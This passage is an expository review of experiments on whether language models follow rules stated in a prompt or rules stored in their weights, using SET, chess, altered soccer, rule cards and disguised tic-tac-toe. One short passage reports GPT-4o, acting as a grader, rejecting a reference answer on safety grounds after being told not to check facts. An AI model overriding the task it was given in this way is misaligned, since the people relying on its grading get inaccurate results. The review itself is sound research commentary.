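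Yet overlap alone doesn't show that a model misused the prompt. Fang and colleagues knew which passages each problem required, so they measured copying from those passages and from the filler separately. DeepSeek copied more from the required passages and less from the filler in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, and five of six other models showed the same pattern. A model may also copy a lot because it is already failing to solve the problem, in which case the copying didn't cause the failure.

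The measure is also weak at detecting answers copied from worked examples. A model that restates the rule of SET before applying it correctly will have a high overlap rate, but one that copies only the word "green" from an example and writes nothing else will have no matching three-token sequence. The rates above also come from long problem texts rather than prompts with solved examples, so they don't estimate how often models copy example answers.

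### Examples that counter a habit

Examples can also make a model rely less on what it learned in training. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. When these models are shown a peacock with three legs, they often answer that it has two. The researchers added examples of other animals with their correct leg counts, and ran similar tests for colour, shape, direction and position.

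With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on images that contradict expectations but by only 2.9 points on ordinary images. If the examples had only taught the format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. Label frequencies can't easily explain the gain either, because the researchers balanced the answers in the examples wherever possible. Across models of around 30 billion parameters from five families, accuracy on the two kinds of image combined rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

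The examples included altered images too, so they may have partly taught the models that the usual answer is unreliable here. That would explain why the 235-billion-parameter model gained 29.4 points when counting legs in altered images but lost 6.3 in ordinary ones. The examples did not give the models an ability they lacked. For plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16, they improved counting at some numbers and worsened it at others. Examples also lowered scores on Absurd World, a test that changes familiar rules, so they do not always weaken a habit.

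### Tests that separate copying from learning

A tester can find out what a model takes from the examples in a prompt by changing one feature of them at a time. Every such test also needs a version without examples, because a model may give an answer such as "green" by default rather than by copying it.

**Swap the example answers.** Suppose the tester exchanges "red" and "green" in the answers to five SET examples and leaves the cards alone:

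| Example cards | Correct third colour | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two green | green | red |
| Red and purple | green | red |
| Green and purple | red | green |
| Red and green | purple | purple |
| Two purple | purple | purple |

The prompt doesn't state the rule, and the question is about two red cards. If the model answers "red", it has probably used the real rule of SET, which must have come from its weights. "Green" suggests that it worked out the exchange from the examples. "Purple" suggests that it copied the last example, which also has two cards of the same colour. One reply is weak evidence, because the model could also have copied "red" from the example with two green cards or repeated the colour in the question. The tester should therefore repeat the test, asking about other pairs and exchanging other colours. If the answers stay correct throughout, the examples contribute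 little beyond format, as in the experiments of Min and colleagues.

**Example answers that cannot fit the final question can reveal copying.** The examples can ask about shapes and the final question about a colour. A model that answers "oval" is copying, because neither the rule nor a sensible guess would produce that answer. If it names a colour, this rules out only copying that ignores the question, and the model may still copy an answer that looks plausible. A subtler test uses colours throughout but leaves the right one out of the example answers. If accuracy is much lower than when the right colour is included, some of the correct answers given when it was included were probably copies.

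**Varying the order** of the examples can show whether the model is copying by position. If the reply changes to match whichever example comes last, it is. A stable reply doesn't rule out copying from the most similar example, wherever it appears. The most influential position can also differ between models. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of their 32 examples, Llama 2 7B did worst with the edited ones at the end, scoring 58.1% compared with 70.1% when they came first. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with them at the start, at 85.2% compared with 92.8%. The proportion of each answer is also worth varying. A model that says "green" more often when more examples end in "green", even for unrelated cards, is following frequencies.

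**Format-only examples.** The tester can replace the cards and colours in the examples with placeholders and keep the layout. If accuracy matches that of the full examples, the model needed only the layout. If the full examples do better, their content helped, and the swap test can help show whether it supplied a rule or an answer to copy. If they do worse, their content is misleading the model, and a tester who used only the full examples would underestimate what it can do.

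## When the prompt changes a rule the model already knows

To test whether a model has stored a rule, a tester can state a different rule in the prompt and see which one the answer follows. If the answer follows the new rule, the model can evidently read and apply it, but its weights may or may not hold the old one. An answer that follows the old rule is better evidence of stored knowledge, because the prompt contradicts that rule. Swapping the answers in worked examples has a similar purpose, but the model then has to infer the change instead of reading it in the prompt.

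### How the test works

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w, which they call a world:

y = f_w(x)

In addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. In base 10, the default world, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, it is 100. Both worlds need the same procedure, which is to add each column and carry. The prompt describes the task and the world, and the model's answer is the reply y′ to which it gives the highest probability:

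h(f, w, x) = argmax P(y′ | prompt_f(f, x), prompt_w(w))

If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both. A gap in performance suggests that the model relies partly on learned patterns that work only under the default rule.

A low score in the altered world could also mean that the model did not understand the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, an easier task whose right answer differs between the original and altered worlds. In base 9, they ask the model what comes after a number such as 28. The answer is 30, but a model still working in base 10 would say 29.

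GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time. With reasoning steps, it still got only 38.6% of two-digit additions right in base 9, compared with 98.2% in base 10. In base 16, which is common in computing, it got 74.0% right. The altered rules are meant to be less common than the default ones, but some surely appear in training text, so a model may have stored them too.

### SET and chess in 2023

For SET, Wu and colleagues generated boards of 12 cards containing exactly one SET. They gave the model two cards from that SET and asked for the third. The prompt stated the full rule in both the ordinary and altered versions of the game, so the model never had to recall it. In the altered version, the rule for colour, shape and shading stayed the same, but exactly two of the three cards had to show the same number of symbols.

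One prompt gives a card with two green empty ovals and a card with one green solid diamond. Under the ordinary rule, the third card must have three green striped squiggles. The altered rule doesn't allow all three numbers to be different, so the third card must have one or two green striped squiggles. The right answer is whichever of those two cards is on the board.

The table gives accuracy on 100 boards. The last column shows the results of the comprehension check, in which the model judged whether three cards formed a SET under the altered rule.

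| Model | Reasoning steps | Ordinary rule | Altered rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | no | 100% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 37% | 7% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 73% | 4% | 55% |
| Claude 1.3 | yes | 64% | 35% | 65% |
| Claude 1.3 | no | 55% | 21% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | yes | 62% | 13% | 46% |
| PaLM 2 | no | 55% | 17% | 68% |

The altered rule makes the task harder, so GPT-4's drop from 100% to 61% may not come only from dependence on the ordinary rule. Passing the check does make that dependence more plausible. The model can work out the third card under the ordinary rule without looking at the board, but under the altered rule two cards always fit, and it has to find which one is on the board. A model that applied the new rule perfectly and then picked one of the two at random would score about 50%.

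GPT-4's direct answers were much worse, at 21%. Its score on the check was also lower, and guessing would have scored about 50% on that yes-or-no question. Some of the failure may therefore come from not taking in the new rule.

The results also don't show how many of the wrong answers were the ordinary third card. Even if most were, that wouldn't prove the model had recalled the ordinary rule, because the altered prompt gives the "all the same or all different" rule for three attributes, and a model could extend it to the fourth.

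In the chess test, the prompt swaps the starting squares of the knights and bishops, and the model has to say whether a short opening is legal. In one opening, White moves the king's pawn and then puts a bishop on e2. On the ordinary board, the bishop starts on f1, so it can reach e2 once the pawn has moved. In the variant, unmoved pawns block both white bishops, so the opening is illegal.

With reasoning steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% on the ordinary board to 53.6% in the variant, and without them it fell from 73.8% to 50.0%. In the check, it always named the right starting squares. These results don't fit a simple return to the old rule. Half of the 400 openings are legal only on the ordinary board and half only in the variant, so a right answer for one board is wrong for the other. If GPT-4 had kept judging by the ordinary board as well as it did before, it would have scored about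 12% in the variant with reasoning steps. Its actual scores were close to chance. It may have used each board half the time, or neither of them properly.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee the default and altered tasks are equally difficult, and they don't conclude that models only recite. Models that did better on a default task usually did better on the altered one too. Worked examples also narrowed the gap. With 16 solved additions as examples, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9, still below its 99.9% in base 10.

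### Absurd soccer

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the problem of difficulty by using a task that needs only counting. In a penalty shoot-out, two teams take five shots each. The prompt states the rules, lists every hit and miss, and asks who won. If the scores are level, the right answer is that both teams won. The prompt also asks the model to work out its reasoning, so the task doesn't test direct answers.

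The researchers compared ordinary soccer with six altered rulesets. They gave 14 models 100 questions per ruleset without examples and another 100 with three worked examples. The table shows mean accuracy across the models.

| Ruleset | Who wins | No examples | Three examples | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soccer | more hits | 96.4% | 84.6% | 11.8 |
| Misses score | fewer hits | 90.7% | 77.8% | 12.9 |
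| Lowest score wins | fewer hits | 95.2% | 82.9% | 12.3 |
| Hits earn ice cream | more hits | 97.1% | 84.4% | 12.7 |
| Hits earn cars | more hits | 96.3% | 84.2% | 12.1 |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | more hits | 96.1% | 83.0% | 13.1 |
| Net at a ball, and misses score | fewer hits | 90.3% | 75.7% | 14.6 |
| Mean | | 94.6% | 81.8% | 12.8 |

Only three of the altered rulesets change who wins, by making the team with fewer hits the winner. Under those, a model that applied ordinary soccer rules would be right only when the teams drew. Each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, so the probability of a draw is 252/1,024, or about 25%. When hits earn ice cream, a model that ignores the change and counts goals is still right, so its answers can't show which rule it used.

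Without examples, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, answered every question correctly. So did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper classes as a non-reasoning model. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy dropped the most when the rule changed so that misses scored, from 81% to 48%. It can't have counted goals every time, or its accuracy would have been closer to 25%.

"Misses score" and "lowest score wins" always produce the same winner, yet the models did worse on the first on average. GPT-4.1 mini did better on the first, with 100% against 78% on the second. The wording of a changed rule can evidently matter as much as its effect on the answer.

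The drop with examples is hard to interpret because the two sets of questions differ. Albright and colleagues took the examples and the final question from the harder half of the earlier questions, those that the fewest models had answered correctly. But the difference in difficulty can't explain the whole drop. Without examples, the models got 5.4% of the questions wrong. If all those errors fell in the harder half, the error rate there would be 10.8% and mean accuracy would be 89.2%, but the observed mean with examples was 81.8%.

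The drop was hardly specific to absurd rules. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on ordinary soccer and by 12.9 when misses scored. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the format of the examples, but they did not test this. Their significance tests compare accuracy with and without examples, not the size of the drop under ordinary and altered rules.

The two reasoning models are a partial exception. With examples, they averaged 99% on ordinary soccer but 91% when misses scored. They also fell to 93% when teams shot a net at a ball, even though the ordinary scoring rule gives the right answer there. So the examples did more harm in the unfamiliar games, but this can't all be because the models reverted to the ordinary scoring rule.

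The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. In six OpenAI and Google models, wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones, meaning the models were less certain of them. As the researchers note, this doesn't establish a pull towards real-world rules, since the errors could be random mistakes.

A small trial with another game gave a similar result. Players take turns opening doors, two of which hide goats. The models scored 98.9% when the winner was the first player to find a goat and 93.3% when it was the last. The gap could also arise because the second rule is slightly harder to follow, since the model has to read to the end.

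### Changes that are easy to miss

Reasoning models don't always follow a changed rule, despite their perfect scores on absurd soccer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made small changes to competition mathematics problems and famous puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B sometimes went back to the standard solution even when they had understood the new condition. The two results are compatible because the soccer prompt sets out a whole game and calls it absurd, while a lightly edited puzzle looks almost exactly like one whose solution the model has seen many times.

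Training a model to reason may not stop it from falling back on what it has memorised. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports cases where fine-tuned models ignored a stated premise and did this. A long answer also gives the model more chances to make this mistake. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) posed 220 open-ended what-if questions and found that the answers tended to drift from the premise.

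Following a changed rule is harder still if the prompt doesn't state it. In *SciGame* (2026), models discover laws of nature from observations, and some of the laws differ from the real ones. With four observations, the models could work out many of the real laws, but on one group of altered laws, which involved time, every model succeeded in only 5.6 to 12.5% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra improved from 9.7% to 16.7% when it could choose its own experiments. *SciGame* attributes the low scores to interference from familiar laws. That may be right, but a model needs far less evidence to recognise a real law, and four observations may be too few to identify an unfamiliar one, even for a model with no expectations.

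### When a document contradicts the weights

An altered rule is one kind of context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes such conflicts from those between two passages in the prompt and from inconsistencies within the weights, which can make a model answer differently when a question is reworded. Most experiments test facts instead of rules, by putting a false or disputed statement in the prompt and checking whether the model repeats it.

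Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that the effect depends on how much knowledge a task requires, and from which source. They first asked each of six models, in several wordings, whether it accepted various answers to a question. They kept the question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. Then they gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model's answer is that boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one might be that a dance party did.

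The instructions varied too:

- When the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question, conflict made little difference.
- When it had to answer from the passage alone, conflict lowered the accuracy of every model. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with it. The paper calls this the largest gap, but its appendix shows one of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.
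- When it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

In the last task, an answer counted as right if the model had accepted it at the start, whether or not it was true. Two further tasks required both points of view.

The models thus drew on both the passage and their weights when they should have used only one of them. Making a passage more persuasive helps when they should use it and hurts when they should ignore it. Sun and colleagues found that adding an explanation to the plausible passages raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 28.5% to 42.2% when it had to use the passage, but lowered it from 18.4% to 6.4% when it had to use its own knowledge.

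This helps explain why a model can repeat an altered rule and still break it. Repeating the rule is close to copying, but finding the third card in SET requires applying the rule, which gives the stored version more chances to interfere.

### Predicting which source wins

Earlier studies of such conflicts had seemingly contradictory results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the document about 96% of the time in a later study by Xie and colleagues. Longpre's team had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to this difference in coherence but does not test that explanation directly.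 The two teams also studied different generations of models, which could explain some of the gap.

Jeripity Venkata's own experiments used 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about films, books and similar works, each with a one-sentence false document. They compare three situations:

- The model sees only the document and the question.
- It has already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then says that a new source disagrees.
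- The prompt says which source to use.

The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. "Little-known" and "well-known" are the lowest and highest thirds by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Document alone | After answering, little-known | After answering, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
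| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so every time in a sample of 100 questions, which is also the source of the last column. For most models, the instruction made by far the largest difference, and Jeripity Venkata calls it the most powerful variable in the study. But for DeepSeek, having already answered reduced use of the document more than the instruction did, partly because DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of those replies.

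Popularity mattered mainly after a model had given its own answer. Models then kept well-known facts more often than obscure ones, although the difference was very small for Gemini. This agrees with earlier research, summarised in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which found that models follow the prompt more when their own belief is weak. But page views are only a rough measure of what a model has stored. Without a document, the five models answered 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of these conflicts were between a false document and a fact the model had wrong or lacked.

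The form of the conversation also affects how often the model follows a document. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single prompt described its previous answer, but only 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared as its own earlier turn. The paper says that only the structure of the conversation changed, but the second version also added the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the model less likely to follow the document.

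Researchers know less about how a network settles such conflicts internally. Some have identified attention heads that seem to favour either the prompt or the weights, but *Memory vs. Context?* cites later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict. Researchers can also steer a model towards one source by altering its internal activity, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove the unaltered model chooses the same way.

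### When the stored answer should win

When a prompt alters the rules of a game, a model that departs from them fails, because the person who sets the rules can't be wrong about them. A document about the world can be wrong, so a "conflict" between the document and the model's answer doesn't always mean that the model has failed.

One of the implausible passages in *Task Matters* says that people can treat toothache at home by sanding off the decayed part of the tooth and applying a few drops of motor oil. If someone with toothache pastes in this passage and asks what to do, the model should rely on its stored knowledge and warn them. But if an editor asks for a summary of the passage's recommendations, the model should include the motor oil.

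GPT-4o made a mistake on the same passage when it acted as a judge. Sun and colleagues asked it whether an answer matched a reference answer, and told it not to check facts. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant to the task. A model that grades altered-rule tests may likewise apply the ordinary rule. For SET, a short program can do the grading instead.

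A model is sometimes clearly right to reject what a document says. Jeripity Venkata generated false statements by drawing replacement answers at random, and one statement named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama 4 Maverick rejected some statements like this, and each rejection counted as resistance to the prompt.

A model that accepts every document is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. When a document conflicts with stored knowledge, a model can give both answers and the source of each instead of choosing one. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites earlier work recommending this approach but finds that models rarely take it.

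With games, the right response depends on what the user is asking. If a user writes "in this version, exactly two cards must show the same number", the model should play by that rule. If a user pastes the same sentence from a website and asks whether people normally play SET that way, the model should use its stored knowledge and answer no.

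## Withholding, stating and disguising the rules

An altered-rule test changes the game, but a tester can also keep the game the same and change only what the prompt reveals about it. The tester can withhold the rules and then supply them, ask the model to state a rule and then act on it, or present the same game under other names. These comparisons need only the model's output, but each can easily lead to a false conclusion.

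### With and without the rules

Suppose one prompt names the card game SET and asks for the third card, and another also states the rule. If the model does much better with the second prompt, it may be able to apply the rule but not recall it unaided. But the second prompt is also longer, and extra text can change a score whatever its content, as filler did on two-link questions. The tester therefore needs a control prompt that replaces the rule with other text of the same length.

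*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a control. In its puzzles, the model draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules decide which paths are valid. One version of the prompt included a rule card, a handwritten statement of how the game works and how to win it. Another included a control text of matched length with general advice, such as deleting a supposed rule as soon as an observation contradicts it. Both texts explained which direction each action moves the path, so the card had no advantage there. Each model played the first five levels of eight games five times, for 40 runs in all. Thinking was off, but the models could write an analysis before choosing their moves.

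For each level it solves, a model scores (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the average number of actions people needed and a is the number the model used. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the points. It gets nothing for unsolved levels, later levels count for more, and the maximum total is 100.

| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rule card | Runs cleared with control text | Runs cleared with rule card |
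|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on similar puzzles | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 8 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

With the rule card, Opus 5 scored 97.8, 34.1 points more than with the control text, which contains no rule. Qwen3.8-27B scored 10.1, a gain of only 1.0. Compared with scores without extra text, the gains were 37.8 and 2.1 points, but half of Qwen's gain also appeared with the control text. Scores without extra text varied a lot between repetitions, so the small differences may be chance.

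Opus 5 could clearly use the rules once it had them. With the control text it scored lower but still cleared all five levels in 34 of 40 runs, so the lower score doesn't mean that it never had the rules. It presumably worked out enough of them as it played, and lost points partly because its experiments used up actions. A score near 100 is also easier to reach with the card, because the people who set the standard had to discover the rules themselves.

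Qwen3.8-27B did badly even when it could read the rules, so its low score without them is little evidence of whether it already knew them. After Ning and colleagues trained it on other puzzles in the same format, it scored 27.5 points higher with the rules card than with the control text. Four of the eight test games combined rule elements from that training, which may have made their cards easier to apply. The trained model ran out of tokens before writing a plan in 57% of its turns with the card, so its score of 47.7 may understate how well it could use the rules.

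The pair of scores is therefore more informative than the difference between them:

| Score without the rules | Score with the rules | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model can use the rules but did not have them from the start, or did not recall them |
| Low | Low | The model can't use the rules well, and may or may not have them stored |
| High | High | The model recalled the rules, worked them out during play or guessed well |
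| High | Low | The rule text was unclear or got in the way |

Many results fall between these extremes. *Baba is LLM* (2025) tested language models on a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules by rearranging words on the board. Listing the active rules in the prompt helped all the models, but GPT-4o still did better than the smaller ones.

Extra text can also lower a score. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, tested a Qwen3.8 model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When they added an automatic summary of the game to every turn, the model completed 41 levels, compared with 45 without it. The summaries took up space, so the program cut the model's record of the conversation 20 times instead of 13.

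A control is just as necessary when a tester gives help after a failure. Aioanei and colleagues went back to four points in failed games, restored the board and the conversation, and let the model continue ten times from each. The model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without help, and in 22 of 40 when the prompt pointed out a board it had not seen. Without the unaided attempts for comparison, the hint would have seemed to turn more than half of the failures into successes.

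### Rules that reach the model another way

Even when the prompt leaves out the rules, a model can learn about them from feedback. In the path puzzles, the game rejects a wrong path and highlights the cells that broke a rule. The model can use this to narrow down the rule, so a good score over a whole game is not evidence that the rule was in its weights. The same would happen in SET if the tester marked each answer before asking the next question. To test for stored knowledge, the tester should put each question in a new conversation or count only answers given before any feedback.

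Conversely, new puzzles may have familiar rules. Four of the eight games in the rule-card experiment combine published rules from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game, and some models' training data may include those rules.

A list of legal moves also reveals much of the rules. In *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), a model could request such a list on every turn, so it could play a legal game without knowing how a knight moves. According to *ChessArena* (2025), putting the list in the prompt almost eliminates illegal moves, so a tester can no longer treat their absence as evidence that the model knows the rules. In SET, the equivalent would be to list every valid SET on the table and ask the model to pick one.

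A list of legal moves can matter a great deal to weaker models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to play chess. The models made no meaningful progress without the legal moves in the prompt, probably because they could not reliably work out the moves themselves. But a list can also make play worse. *ChessArena* reports that models given one often chose a move without much analysis, and often found better moves in the same position without it.

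### Stating a rule and acting on it

A tester can also ask the model to state the rule. If the rule isn't in the prompt, a correct statement is good evidence that the model has it, but doesn't show that the model can use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to follow it.

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in the same sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol played six puzzle games by looking at screenshots and clicking or dragging, with a rule card in some sessions but not in others. Five times per session, the researchers asked it to state the rules. They kept its answers out of the conversation it used for playing, because rereading them could have changed the play that the question was meant to explain.

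By the end of a session, the card had raised the share of rules stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels completed only from 50% to 60%. When a program opened the games and advanced the levels, leaving only the puzzles to the model, the card raised correct rules from 52.3% to 81.3% and completed levels from 62.5% to 65.4%. With two other GPT-5.6 models included, the gain averaged about nine points but varied widely between games. The study had no control text of the same length, so some of the gain may not come from the rules.

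A 45-point rise in one percentage doesn't have to produce a similar rise in another, since one difficult level can block all the later ones. It is more telling that the model left levels unsolved in 7 of the 16 sessions where it ended up stating every rule correctly.

Without the card, the model stated only about 14% of the rules correctly when first asked. The final figure of 43% mainly measures what it learned from the game, because it got most of those rules right only after it had started playing. To test stored knowledge, a tester should ask for the rules before the first move.

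In Bolt Unscrew, one of the games, a player can know the rules and still lose. Screws hold boards in place, and a screw can move only to an empty hole. If a move fills the last hole without freeing a board, no screw can move and the level is lost. In one hard level, a model and a correct solution both removed four boards in three moves and had two empty holes left. The solution's next move freed three more boards and reopened a hole, whereas the model filled both holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached.

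Zhang and colleagues examined 73 moves that models made with one hole left, in runs without the card. Of these, 55 lost the level, including 28 that the model had predicted would release a board. The rule about empty holes is simple, but applying it well requires predicting what each move will release.

Strategic advice can have just as little effect. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a model's notes correctly stressed mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, but the model still ran out of legal moves and lost 11 to 25.

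Aioanei and colleagues found the same gap in a game where a key has to match a goal in shape, colour and orientation. At the start of the third level, the model detected the new colour-changing tile in all four recorded attempts, and once called it a "color wheel". In three of those attempts, it still went to the goal first, with the key the wrong colour, and lost a life.

A model can also complete a level while misunderstanding the rule. In another attempt at this game, the model stepped on a tile that turns the key but believed it had collected an object. The key happened to match, so the model reached the goal, and it corrected its mistake only later.

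### Weak players who know the rules

Losing a game is poor evidence that a player doesn't know the rules. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four. Each model won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, but none of its ten games against a moderately strong search program. The models could evidently follow the rules but played too poorly to beat the program.

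In chess tests by Kolasani and colleagues, OpenAI's older o3 won 90% of its games against a random opponent at its low reasoning setting and drew the rest. Its estimated rating against a chess program was 758, slightly above the average for players on Chess.com. o3 could ask for the legal moves, so its legal play doesn't show that it knew the rules, and its low rating can come from weak play rather than uncertainty about them.

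Tests of rule use should therefore have answers that don't depend on skill, such as whether a move is legal. Even then, results depend on the form of the question. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language. With the same chess rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out the position after a given move 85% of the time, but listed all the legal moves without error only 15% of the time. SET has an advantage here because any two cards have exactly one correct third card.

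### The same game in disguise

If a model knows a game by name, a tester can change the name and how the game is presented while keeping the rules equivalent. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on the familiar version.

Rada and Lisý did this with tic-tac-toe. Their mildest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers fit into a magic square:

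| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers from 1 to 9 does. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking a square. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. In the last version, players try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and each jump length can be claimed only once.

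Every prompt included the rules, so these experiments test remembered strategy more than remembered rules. The table shows the percentage of moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent, excluding positions where every move was equally good. The figures in brackets are the percentages of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary game | B and W | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River |
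|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83.0) | 88.8 (93.1) | 78.5 (42.4) | 84.4 (48.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (99.8) | 99.1 (92.2) | 99.1 (25.6) | 70.3 (18.9) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (99.6) | 98.6 (63.3) | 72.1 (43.5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49.4) | 100 (58.0) | 99.5 (43.5) | 99.1 (71.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (97.6) | 100 (99.3) | 100 (82.7) | 100 (97.8) |

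Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly, but it could have used remembered strategy throughout instead of working everything out from the stated rules, since it named tic-tac-toe in most of its reasoning, even in the river story. The bracketed figures are minimums, because a model may recognise a game without writing its name. Disguised versions of Nim, a game about removing stones from piles, were easy to recognise too. In one of them, the players dim light bulbs instead of removing stones.

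Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results are better evidence for reasoning. With a total of 30, it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its summaries but still played almost perfectly. Rada and Lisý conclude that the remaining mistakes come more from reasoning during play than from faulty recall, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out recall once a model has recognised the game. A stronger test would compare the moves a model makes when it names the game in its reasoning with those it makes when it doesn't.

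A drop in performance is ambiguous as well, because a disguise can make the game harder even for a model that has memorised nothing. In the river version, the model has to read a story, keep track of jumps and add them up. GPT-5.4 wrote about 810 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,590 in the river version.

The choice of replacement words also matters. Świechowski and colleagues replaced names such as "capture" in their formally described games with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. The table shows how often each model worked out the exact game state after five moves, averaged over the 35 games.

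| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially on a second measure that gives credit for partly correct states. But GPT-OSS lost most of its accuracy. Dictionary words did the most harm overall, perhaps because their everyday meanings interfered with their roles in the game. A model might do worse for the same reason if a tester renamed the colours in SET "chair", "forest" and "river".

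Even replacing a game's names with random strings doesn't isolate the effect of remembering the game. The original names may help a model recall chess, but they also make a long list of rules easier to follow. A fairer comparison would also test an invented game, once with meaningful names and once with random ones. If the model's score on the invented game dropped just as much, the loss would have little to do with remembering particular games.

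Renaming also needs a comparison with the real names. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked three models to program 12 renamed board games from their rules. Tic-tac-toe became "Peridot", with pieces called A and V. The six well-known games accounted for 55.8% of the error-free programs but 38.4% of the errors, perhaps because the models recognised them or because those games are easier to program. The study didn't test the games under their real names, so it can't show what effect renaming had.

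### Rules that the model invents

A model can also follow a rule that the prompt doesn't contain. This differs from overlooking a stated rule, as when most of the checkers programs in *Boardwalk* failed to enforce compulsory captures, though Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their description of that rule may have been unclear.

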